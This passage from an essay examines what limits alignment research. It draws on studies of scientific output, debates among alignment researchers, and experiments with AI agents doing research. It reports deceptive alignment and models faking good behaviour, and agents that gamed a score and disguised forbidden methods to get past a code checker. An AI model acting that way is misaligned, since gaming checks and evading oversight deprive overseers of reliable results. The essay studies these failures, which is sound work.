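Ability and contact with colleagues have effects of similar size on ordinary research output. Scoring one standard deviation higher at the IMO is associated with roughly 30% more publications, and losing access to the enemy's best research reduced American biochemists' output by about 30%. Losing a single coauthor reduced output by between 5% and 17%. Both effects are far larger for the rarest achievements. IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, and isolation nearly eliminated scientists' chance of producing Nobel-nominated work.

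The comparison probably understates the effect of ability, because one standard deviation among IMO competitors is a small part of the range in the population. Raising someone's ability by a full population standard deviation could have a much larger effect. The effect could also be smaller than one would estimate from scores and careers, because part of the link between them comes from training and opportunity.

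Iaria and colleagues found that, under isolation, scientists with above-average output before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as those below average. The more productive group accounted for the whole decline in Nobel-nominated work. This suggests that ability could not replace contact. Iaria and colleagues conclude that access to frontier research and the quality of a scientist reinforce each other.

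If abler scientists lose more papers than others when they lose contact with colleagues, this shows that ability did not protect them, but not that they depend on contact more in proportion to their output. Suppose that output is ability multiplied by access, and that with full access one scientist would write ten papers and another would write one. If access falls by half, the first loses five papers and the second loses half a paper. The first loses ten times as much, but both lose half their output.

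Which group had the larger proportional loss depends on the baseline. The less productive scientists lost more relative to their prewar output, but the more productive ones lost more relative to their average output over the whole period from 1905 to 1930. Neither figure is reliable, because the less productive group had published so little before the war that a tiny change in its output is a large percentage.

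The simplest account that fits the evidence is that discovery depends on ability multiplied by contact, as in the model with p and q. Each is then worth more when there is more of the other. Srinivasa Ramanujan is an extreme example. Working almost alone in India, he rediscovered many results that European mathematicians already knew and found astonishing new ones. He had written to other mathematicians in England without success before G. H. Hardy answered him in 1913 and brought him to Cambridge. Together, his talent and the contact achieved more than extra contact would have for an average clerk or extra talent would have for Ramanujan in isolation.

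This weakens the case for any alignment plan that ignores either ability or contact with colleagues. Researchers with enhanced intelligence would waste much of their ability without good supervisors or collaborators, and the most able students would gain the most from excellent teaching.

### Discoveries that nobody has made

All these studies count outcomes that scientists achieve regularly, such as papers, patents and prizes. Iaria and colleagues could measure the effect of isolation on Nobel-nominated work because more than 200 people in their data did such work. For a discovery that nobody has made, the count is zero whatever advantages people have, so the same method can't show whether those advantages help.

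A result about averages may also be the wrong guide to a single problem. A coauthor's death might reduce someone's output by 8% because the two would have written routine papers together, but it could equally prevent a conversation that would have led to a breakthrough. The data would show slightly fewer papers in either case, but only the lost conversation matters if the aim is to solve one particular problem.

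Citations and prizes also reflect only the work that other scientists recognised. If someone had published a correct solution to alignment in a paper that few people read or understood, these data would count its author as unproductive. The studies therefore cannot test the boldest claim about transmission, that such a solution already exists.

The studies of precocious children and IMO competitors can't test the claim that alignment needs people more able than anyone alive, and neither can the history of science. The studies found no level at which extra ability stopped helping, which is what people who favour enhancement would expect. But a trend that continues up to the most able living people doesn't show how much ability a particular unsolved problem requires, or whether anyone alive has it.

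The fields in these studies also had good ways to find out who was right. Biochemists cut off from Germany could still run experiments, and mathematicians who lost a supervisor could still check proofs. Where such checks are weak, researchers depend more on each other's judgement, so contact could matter more than it did in biochemistry. Contact could also do more harm, because colleagues who share a mistake have little to correct them.

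## What the record of alignment research shows

Alignment researchers have only weak ways to check one another's ideas, but they argue in public. Much of the field's history survives in forum posts, comments and chat logs, so readers can trace an idea from the person who had it to the people who took it up or ignored it. A few well-documented cases show what went wrong in particular attempts to share an idea, though not how often good ideas get lost.

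### The conversations between Yudkowsky and Ngo

In September 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, set up private chat channels for people who disagreed about how hard alignment is. One of the first pairs was Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, and Soares moderated. Ngo and Yudkowsky published their messages almost unedited. Yudkowsky opened by saying he hoped they could fully settle the question that day.

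Yudkowsky wanted to convey that very different abilities share most of their machinery. He thought an AI good enough to do original alignment research would be close to one that could take over the world, just as a system that drives red cars superbly would be close to one that can drive blue cars. Ngo wanted to convey that an AI might understand the world better than people do while being much less driven to pursue goals, because human ambition comes from evolution and AI systems have a different history. He expected a long period in which such systems could help with alignment before they became dangerous.

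Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a system might prove a hard theorem such as the abc conjecture by memorising shallow patterns and searching widely, without becoming a threat. Ngo then asked what theorem-proving, alignment research and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky answered that he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone, and that some ideas "defeat my abilities as an explainer". He argued instead that people who don't know what two abilities share will overestimate how easily the first can exist without the second. Ngo pointed out the opposite mistake, that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone ignorant of eyes and ears would expect any thinking being to both see and hear. Since ignorance can lead to either mistake, his argument could not replace the missing explanation.

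In their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed expected utility, the theory that a rational agent weighs the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky said that to understand the concept as he did, Ngo would need to do homework exercises that he did not know how to prescribe. One might be to find a few dozen examples of agents whose choices violate the theory and work out how to take money from each. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a dollar for each swap, can end up with what they started with and three dollars less. People acquire this kind of tacit knowledge through practice, which is hard to get from a chat log.

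Ngo asked instead for successful predictions that the theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions are so basic that everyone already knows them, for instance that people want some things more than others, or that if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they look for another. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) reproduces Ngo's later explanation of why this did not satisfy him. Ngo said that Yudkowsky had the abstraction in his head and he did not, so he could not tell whether it was a precise concept or a suggestive metaphor, like the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity. He asked for predictions because he could not get the full explanation he would have preferred. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He compared it to demanding that Newton prove the power of calculus by making something valuable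 with it, instead of asking him how he knew that his calculus fitted the planets.

Yudkowsky and Ngo cleared up some misunderstandings in their debate. Yudkowsky had said that people should prepare for a "miracle", and Ngo took this to mean an event with almost no chance of happening. Once Yudkowsky explained that he meant unexpected good luck that people could exploit, Ngo became much less sure how far they disagreed. But when Soares noticed that they were talking past each other and suggested that each paraphrase the other, Yudkowsky said this would be harder for him than usual because he found Ngo's kind of doubt painful to type out. Ngo had spent so much of the debate asking about Yudkowsky's beliefs that he afterwards set out his own at length in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*.

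### What outsiders took from the conversations

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, sent Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft summary of their discussion. Although he had the full transcript and years of practice, both corrected him. Shah had written that Yudkowsky found one of Ngo's proposals plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it was not plausible at all, although Shah had taken the word from Yudkowsky's own comments. Yudkowsky also objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had chosen his arguments to answer Ngo's questions and would have given someone else different ones. Ngo rejected a sentence implying that people would not use limited AI systems to do things that would destroy the world.

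But Shah's own disagreements did not depend on these details. He strongly agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI making world-changing plans would have to reason about consequences, and that this is frightening. He was more hopeful because he thought partial safety measures might work up to the level of intelligence people need, an AI might end up with good enough goals without much effort, and people would avoid some of the riskiest projects. Clearer writing by Yudkowsky would have improved Shah's summary, but it probably would not have changed his mind.

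A later discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), contains a small success, in which Wentworth used a good example to explain in a few paragraphs an idea that Yudkowsky had not managed to explain himself. Yudkowsky often spoke of his "mainline", and Christiano said that he might not understand the term. Shah took it to mean thinking about one future and ignoring the rest, which seemed such a bad way to reason that he assumed he had misunderstood. Wentworth then described a technique from mathematical modelling, in which you find one concrete example that meets all of your conditions before proving things from them, to make sure that they don't contradict each other. Soares made the same point by saying that someone who claims to imagine a number that is both even and odd does not prove it by showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd. Shah agreed that the technique was very useful, though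 he would not have called it a mainline.

These conversations are the best record of a failure to share understanding in alignment. Ngo was capable, patient and willing to spend many hours, but he still left without understanding the central idea. Someone who thinks the field lacks intelligence could reply that a more intelligent listener would not have needed the exercises. Yudkowsky made almost the same point when he said that he would foresee how the exercises would change his mind and change it right away, and that most people don't.

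Yudkowsky's idea may also be wrong, or much less certain than he thought, in which case Ngo was right not to absorb it. Yudkowsky said in the second conversation that he expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars, but companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several cities. His record is still disputed. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which goes back over his 2022 list of dangers, one person claimed that many of his opponents had predicted events better than he had. Another replied that this was true of Christiano and almost nobody else, and that the gap was small. Christiano had also apparently lost a bet about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad. Given this evidence, neither man's failure to persuade proves that the audience was at fault.

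### A million words

In her *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who has worked with MIRI, divides the field into "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers broadly expect to align AI by improving present methods, while Poets, including Kosoy, think alignment needs deeper theory. She says Christiano's list is hard to follow in places because he answers Yudkowsky's claims without restating them.

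In the comments on Kosoy's review, Yudkowsky left solving alignment to enhanced people. When others complained that he should share his own guesses, Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, pointed to the million or more words Yudkowsky had already written. Another commenter asked whether anyone had read them all and now understood his approach. Kosoy herself seemed to have misunderstood a major part of it after about eight years at MIRI.

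Pace's answer depended on the standard. He thought Yudkowsky had failed to get many people to think about the problem as he does, but that nearly everyone fails by this standard, since reading Shannon, for example, does not teach people to think like Shannon. He thought Yudkowsky had succeeded a little, though not enough, in getting some readers to do research that Yudkowsky would consider at all on the right track. Pace's examples were several people at MIRI, Wentworth, the independent researcher Wei Dai, and a 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation. His best example of someone who had learned the whole approach was Soares, but Pace could not say how much Soares had learned from the writing, how much from working beside Yudkowsky, and how much he had worked out by himself.

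At 250 words a minute, a million words take about 67 hours to read, or less than two working weeks, so reading time was not the obstacle. MIRI staff are prominent in Pace's list, which suggests that people learned something by working together that they could not get from the text, as the builders of the TEA laser did. But MIRI would naturally have hired people who already understood Yudkowsky's writing, so the list may only reflect MIRI's hiring.

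Pace mainly blamed the difficulty of studying the subject directly, because nobody has a collection of superintelligent systems to experiment on, rather than limited intelligence or the difficulty of sharing understanding. He also accepted that the success of engineering had drawn people away from theory, and that Yudkowsky's approach might be too flawed to be productive.

### A theory with very few readers

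Kosoy's research programme, infra-Bayesianism, is a harder test because it has definitions and proofs, while Yudkowsky's work is in essays. It starts from a weakness of ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a list of complete descriptions of the world and shifts belief towards those that predict well. This works if one of the descriptions is true, but the real world includes computers and other agents at least as complicated as the agent itself, so its list can't contain a true description.

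An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some things unspecified because it is a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff in the worst case across that set. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet that pays $90 on red is worth $30 on average. The same bet on black is worth between nothing and $60, so the agent values it at nothing and prefers red.

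Economists have used this rule for decades. Learning over time is the difficult part, because an agent that discards the possibilities it has ruled out can start to contradict its earlier plans. To avoid this, Kosoy and her collaborator Alex Appel had the agent also track how well it would have done in situations that did not arise. Their 2020 posts needed long separate sections for the proofs.

Several people tried to make infra-Bayesianism easier to learn. Kosoy explained it in a long podcast interview in 2021, Adam Shimi wrote a guide to the original posts, and Jan Kirchner wrote an elementary introduction in 2022. David Matolcsi studied it for about three and a half months with Kosoy as his mentor, but wrote in *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) that he was still not close to understanding it in detail. He also reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully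 understood the original posts.

The theory had three readers after more than two years, even though the usual remedies of introductions, exercises and a mentor were available. That looks like a clear failure of transmission, and a serious one if the theory matters for alignment, but those who think ability is scarce can reasonably say that few people can learn such mathematics and fewer still can extend it. Matolcsi's case also suggests a simpler reason for the small audience, since he learned enough to doubt that the theory would help as much as its inventors hoped. A researcher deciding whether to spend half a year on the subject has no experiment to consult, and most of those who looked at it may have chosen sensibly given what they knew.

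### Two ideas that spread

Other ideas reached most of the field within a year or two. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training is a search for a network that scores well on some measure, and they pointed out that the network it finds may itself search for ways to reach a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its goal may differ from the one the developers trained for. If it also understands that it is in training, it may behave well until training ends, which they called deceptive alignment.

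Yudkowsky had described much the same danger several years earlier under the name "optimization daemons", on the half-finished website Arbital, but few people outside his circle took it up. Hubinger and his colleagues added definitions and diagrams, divided the argument into five short posts, and named each way things could go wrong. Others soon wrote simpler versions, including one "for twelve-year-olds". Because the central idea stayed the same while the explanation changed, this is probably the strongest single case for the view that bad explanations hold back alignment research.

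However, like Maxwell with Faraday, the 2019 team added to the ideas they explained, for instance by working out which conditions make a mesa-optimiser more likely. Their audience was also larger than Yudkowsky's and had just watched neural networks become much more capable. And more people picked up the paper's vocabulary than understood it. The paper used "inner alignment" to name the problem of giving a system the goal it was trained for, but by late 2020 people were using the term in several senses, so Hubinger published a clarification.

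Later, in experiments that began in 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play the game well but had learned the wrong goal, though the result does not show that it was searching for plans internally.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger checked the old worries against current models. At the start of 2024, he had estimated a 20% to 25% chance of catastrophe from training AI systems on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because such tasks reward gathering resources and power. Two years later he still considered this the most worrying possibility, but developers had done little training of that kind and so had hardly encountered it. Models had faked good behaviour, but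 they did it badly, often stating their reasons in text that researchers could read. Better explanation has helped almost everyone in the field understand the 2019 idea, but its central prediction remains untested and the problem it describes remains unsolved.

The other idea is a tool for interpretability. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and Korean text, so looking at units one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a long list of "features". Training it minimises

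reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

The first term keeps the rewriting accurate. The second, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, keeps the number of active features small. In autumn 2023 two teams, one at Anthropic, reported that the features were much easier to interpret than the units. Anthropic's team had split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. By summer 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had applied the method to far larger models, with millions of features, and dozens of students and independent researchers were using it.

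### Why some ideas spread and others did not

The three technical programmes differ in several ways at once.

| | What a newcomer could do within weeks | Short explanation | Way to check claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | Follow the first examples | Yes, of the first steps | Proof only |
| Mesa-optimisation | Use the terms and join the debate | Yes, of the whole idea | Argument at first, experiments later |
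| Sparse autoencoders | Train one and publish results | Yes, with code | Experiment from the start |

Sparse autoencoders have the advantage over infra-Bayesianism in ease, explanation and feedback, so comparing the two can't show which of these made sparse autoencoders more popular. Mesa-optimisation helps a little to separate the causes, because it spread before anyone had a convincing test of it. An idea can therefore become popular without feedback, at least if people can use it in argument.

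In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a method closely related to sparse autoencoders to a language model. They explained it clearly enough, but it attracted much less attention than sparse autoencoders did in 2023. By then, more people were looking for a way around the problem of units that respond to many things, and Anthropic's researchers had spent the previous year explaining why the problem arises. Readers who already knew about the problem needed much less persuasion to accept a solution.

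Feedback did give researchers a way to tell when to stop. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and gave the technique a lower priority. Researchers had been enthusiastic about it for about a year and a half before a fair comparison dampened their interest. Mesa-optimisation and infra-Bayesianism have never been put to a test that could settle as much, so their supporters and doubters can keep their views indefinitely.

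Wentworth would read the same history less favorably. Sparse autoencoders gave people quick, visible results, and he expects such results to lead researchers to choose easy problems over important ones. If he is right, an idea's fast uptake shows that it was convenient, and the field has succeeded at sharing understanding partly because it avoided the hard questions.

### Explainers and mentors

In April 2022 Wentworth published *Call for Distillers*, which asked for people who would properly understand difficult technical work and rewrite it with the intuitions and examples that the original had left out. Wentworth also thinks the field has recruited the wrong researchers, but new recruits, such as physicists, would still need clear explanations to learn from. Students held a distillation contest the same spring, and Robert Miles's educational website later paid people to write clear answers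 to common questions.

The effect of distillation (writing clear accounts of existing theories) on research is hard to find, partly because many theories have few potential readers. If a good account takes 1,000 hours to write and saves each reader 40, it needs 25 serious readers to save as much time as it took. Mesa-optimisation had hundreds of serious readers, but infra-Bayesianism may not have 25 people who would read even an excellent account to the end. Distillation therefore saves the most time for ideas that are already becoming popular, and the least for the neglected ideas that proponents of the transmission view worry about most. It could still be worthwhile if one extra reader goes on to do something important.

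Introductory writing also tends to teach the vocabulary first. A researcher who had taught alignment observed that people who learn it through a single approach often know the terms and some of the concepts but have trouble contributing, criticising or teaching. He blamed the field for borrowing methods from science, engineering, philosophy and theoretical computer science without telling newcomers which one an argument relies on.

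Mentoring programmes try to pass on this missing part. The largest, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), has paired newcomers with established researchers for a few months at a time since the winter of 2021–22. In its 2024 survey of alumni, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. MATS also says its participants helped develop lines of research including sparse autoencoders.

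This fits Waldinger's evidence that doctoral students did much worse after losing good supervisors. But MATS admits only a small share of its applicants, chosen partly for commitment and skill, and many of those it admits would have entered the field anyway. Alumni who have left the field may also be less likely to answer a survey. Measuring what the mentoring adds would require comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Even that comparison would measure careers, which are easier to count than understanding. Matolcsi spent his months with Kosoy as part of MATS, and by his own account he still did not fully master her theory.

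MATS staff asked 31 people at technical safety organisations whom they wanted to hire. Demand was strongest for capable experimenters who could make steady progress on an existing line of research, though larger teams also wanted managers. Few asked for a genius or a full-time explainer, which counts somewhat against both views. However, employers ask for people who suit the work they already do, so their answers may not show what the field as a whole lacks.

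### Whether progress grew with the field

Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2022 that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and about 100 more on policy and other non-technical questions. In September 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500. The number of technical workers doubled in three years, or grew about 26% a year. He probably missed some academics because he counted mainly by organisation, and safety work inside AI companies is hard to separate from ordinary product work.

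Researchers now publish far more papers, routinely test models before release, and have real examples of problems that were speculative in 2019. Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned". But over the same years researchers gained much better models to study and far more computing power to study them with, and either could account for much of the improvement.

The lack of a general solution is weaker evidence than it seems about what limits alignment research. If each researcher had a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one, doubling their number from 300 to 600 would raise the chance that anyone succeeds from 0.3% to 0.6%. With either number, there would almost certainly still be no solution. One would expect failure so far if discovery is very unlikely, if the field fails to recognise solutions, or if the solution depends on experiments with systems that do not exist yet.

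Growth also adds to the research debt that Olah and Carter describe. At ten hours for each person's main idea, keeping up with 600 technical researchers would take about three years of full-time reading. People cope by ignoring most of the research. A commenter in one discussion of early-stage research complained that isolated alignment researchers each invent their own vocabulary, so a search doesn't reveal that someone else has already had the same idea. He proposed a website where readers earn credit for linking two posts that make the same point in different words. Language models can now find some of these matches, which may be an easier way to spread understanding than writing more textbooks.

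### People who hold back or do not listen

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argued in 2022 that information about the danger of AI spread too slowly because researchers were nervous about saying what they privately thought. He thought introductions to the subject already existed in every style and for every audience. But in his view, machine-learning researchers who changed their minds rarely told their colleagues, because the subject sounded like science fiction and raising it might look like an attack on the field. He recommended being much blunter.

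An engineer who had worked in a large company's AI laboratory said that raising the long-term dangers of AI over lunch was considered bad manners there. It distracted people from their work, implied that the work might be harmful, and marked the speaker as a member of a strange internet community. He concluded that good arguments would achieve little with such colleagues, who based their sense of responsibility on what their peers would praise or condemn.

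Another respondent said that the alignment community has the same trouble with ideas it finds unwelcome. He believed that nobody can keep a very capable AI aligned in the long run, and he offered people hour-long calls to explain why. Some were too busy, and others fitted his terms into concepts they already had, sometimes repeating the opposite of what he had just said. He estimated that clearing up these misunderstandings took at least five times as long as explaining the argument to someone who listened.

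One would equally expect his experience if he had found something important or if he was mistaken and his listeners could tell. Still, habits of silence are different from both low ability and poor explanation, and they may be easier to change. Yudkowsky's manner could be part of the problem. One reader complained that most people come away from his writing believing that they should keep quiet even if they think they have a solution, because they are not Yudkowsky and can't think correctly about such things. If that is the usual effect, a programme to find rare talent could discourage the people it is looking for.

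### Problems that decision-makers can see

Researchers also have to make themselves understood outside the field. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release the AI anyway. Dai accepts that legibility is a matter of degree.

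From this he concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may even make one more likely. Suppose there are ten problems, leaders can see four of them, and researchers solve one a year. If researchers work only on the visible four, leaders release the system after four years with six problems unsolved. If they divide their effort equally between visible and hidden problems, the release comes after eight years with two unsolved. If somebody makes all ten visible, leaders wait ten years and none remain. The most valuable work in this example is explaining the hidden problems to leaders, rather than to other researchers.

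The argument depends on leaders waiting. One commenter thought that competition would push companies to release a system even if everyone could see a 20% chance of a catastrophic unsolved problem. In that case, solving visible problems is still useful because it makes a release that would happen anyway less dangerous. Another objected that a half-visible problem often becomes clearer as people work on it, so the two kinds of work are hard to separate. A third, commenting on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, agreed with much of the rest of the post but was not very worried that progress on visible problems would make leaders overconfident. Work on visible problems might also do direct harm, for instance if training on human ratings taught a model to hide its faults better.

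Wei Dai has spent years trying to make such problems understood, with discouraging results. His *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the possibility that AI systems will be bad at philosophy and so mislead the safety research that depends on them, the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the problem of illegible problems itself. He found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about getting all of them across to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort. Pace had named him as one of the few readers who turned Yudkowsky's writing into new research, so he is evidently good at absorbing difficult ideas, but he has still found it hard to convey his own.

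## What AI systems doing research show

A developer can run a thousand copies of an AI system, each starting with everything the system learned in training. A human researcher such as Wei Dai can write only a limited number of posts, and nobody can copy his knowledge directly to another researcher. AI systems doing research therefore add a lot of reasoning and avoid much of the work of bringing newcomers up to date. If alignment research still stalls once many such systems are available, the obstacle may be checking, understanding or using their results. But the systems may also lack some ability that good human researchers have, so a stall alone would not show which explanation is right.

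Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems can solve alignment. In spring 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for trying anyway in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Human researchers are slow and scarce, and AI systems that matched the best experts at every part of alignment research would be neither. He argues that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. He accepts that people may not be clever enough to build even this system, in which case he suggests turning to enhanced human researchers.

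Carlsmith pays most attention to how people would judge the research. In the easiest kind to judge, which he calls "number-go-up", they only check whether a score improved. In normal science they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is right, and they have a good record of doing so. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can do little except think about it, and their record is much worse. Alignment research includes all three kinds, and AI systems have done better at some than at others.

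### Ten faults that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI systems research tasks where the goal is to raise a measurable score. They chose ten faults in language models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, they picked a small open model to repair and three to five benchmarks (standard tests that are scored automatically).

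Each run began with four AI agents surveying the existing research. Five others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and the score went to a forum that the other agents could read. The rules banned training on the benchmarks' questions or on answers from a stronger model.

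On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. This favours methods that improve the behaviour in general over those that improve it on only one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

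For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced nearly all the faults when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

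The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test their ideas and improve them, whereas the agents scored about 150 methods for each fault. If the agents worked at an even pace over the 48 hours, they scored about three methods an hour and had roughly 20 results by the time they overtook the people. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' success. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The tests that the agents never saw are better evidence that the methods work, but they don't make the comparison with people fairer.

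Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Both had first read the same research, most of it by people, so the result doesn't show that the agents had no use for human understanding. When the team left out the survey of that research in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Without the forum, they closed 17.1% instead of 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be due to chance. If they are real, even identical copies of a system benefit from sharing results, because none of them automatically knows what another has just found.

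Identical copies also tend to have the same ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so the 150 attempts contained far fewer than 150 independent ideas. This did no visible harm, since scores kept rising while the variety of methods fell slightly. Forcing the agents to propose something new produced a method that, in the Petri tests, did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

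Another experiment came closer to the hard part of alignment, overseeing a system more capable than the overseer. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The repaired model scored 65% on the Petri tests, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the tests covered only the same ten faults.

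Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because good tests for them already existed, and they warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to judge. They also expect some faults to appear only when a system works for days at a time. Each attempt to repair those faults would take much longer, while capabilities research would still get quick results.

The agents sometimes cheated, which also limits how far people can rely on them. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which one called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A few disguised a forbidden method to get it past the program that approved their code. None of the methods the team reported came from an attempt it had caught. However, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on whether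 an agent had cheated, so the count may miss tricks that this model tends to overlook.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work closer to normal science. Researchers who had written two unpublished papers shared the central question of each. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, processors for experiments and full access to the internet. The answers had not been published, so the agent could not look them up. The researchers who had supplied the question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

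The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their $3,000 budget. The authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

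The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. The criticism was sound and in plain language, so poor explanation cannot account for their failure to turn it into better research. They probably lacked judgement, which is part of ability. More agents of the same kind would probably not have helped, since these ones did not use the resources they had.

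Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The team plans to test more papers with newer models, so the result may soon be outdated.

Acceptance through ordinary peer review is weak evidence that an AI system can do good research. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. If each of 30 worthless papers has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 79%.

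Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both studies, which makes the contrast between them more informative.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known fault | Answer an open research question |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Feedback during the work | A reliable score for every method | Written criticism from AI reviewers |
| Final judge | Tests that the agents never saw | Authors of the original paper |
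| Result | Improvement on all ten faults | Both papers rejected |

The same model succeeded when it had a score showing which ideas worked and failed when it had to decide for itself what good evidence would be. This supports the view that a lack of feedback limits research. It also fits the view that alignment needs more intelligence, because a better researcher would have succeeded without the score. The tasks differed in other ways too, so a cleaner test would give agents the same question with and without a score.

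### Errors that reviewers do not catch

The two studies had benchmarks or experts to judge the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about research that nobody can judge reliably. It sets aside the possibility that AI systems sabotage the research on purpose. It also sets aside failure to find a solution, since people would then at least know that they had failed. Its concern is that people will believe they have succeeded when they have not. The argument of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* has six steps:

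1. Each generation of AI systems helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming. A developer releases the next generation if that probability is low enough.
2. Making the estimate involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The estimate will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI systems do the work.
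4. People will find errors in AI-written research harder to notice than errors in human research.
5. Alignment researchers can't wait for experience to reveal such errors, because by then the developer may have released a dangerous system.
6. AI systems must therefore do these tasks well the first time, and nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to do so.

One difficult task is inferring real behaviour from test results. A developer cannot put a powerful system in charge of something dangerous just to see whether it behaves. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results show about the real system.

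The other main difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose you think a system has a 50% chance of scheming, and then read ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, which puts its probability at about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, and after reading them you still think there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 10% (0.2 × 0.5, plus a little), a hundred times higher, even if no individual paper contains a mistake.

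Step 4 is the most important for the question of whether adding AI researchers will help. The paper gives five reasons for it:

- Training rewards AI systems for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
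- Copies of the same system share the same weaknesses.
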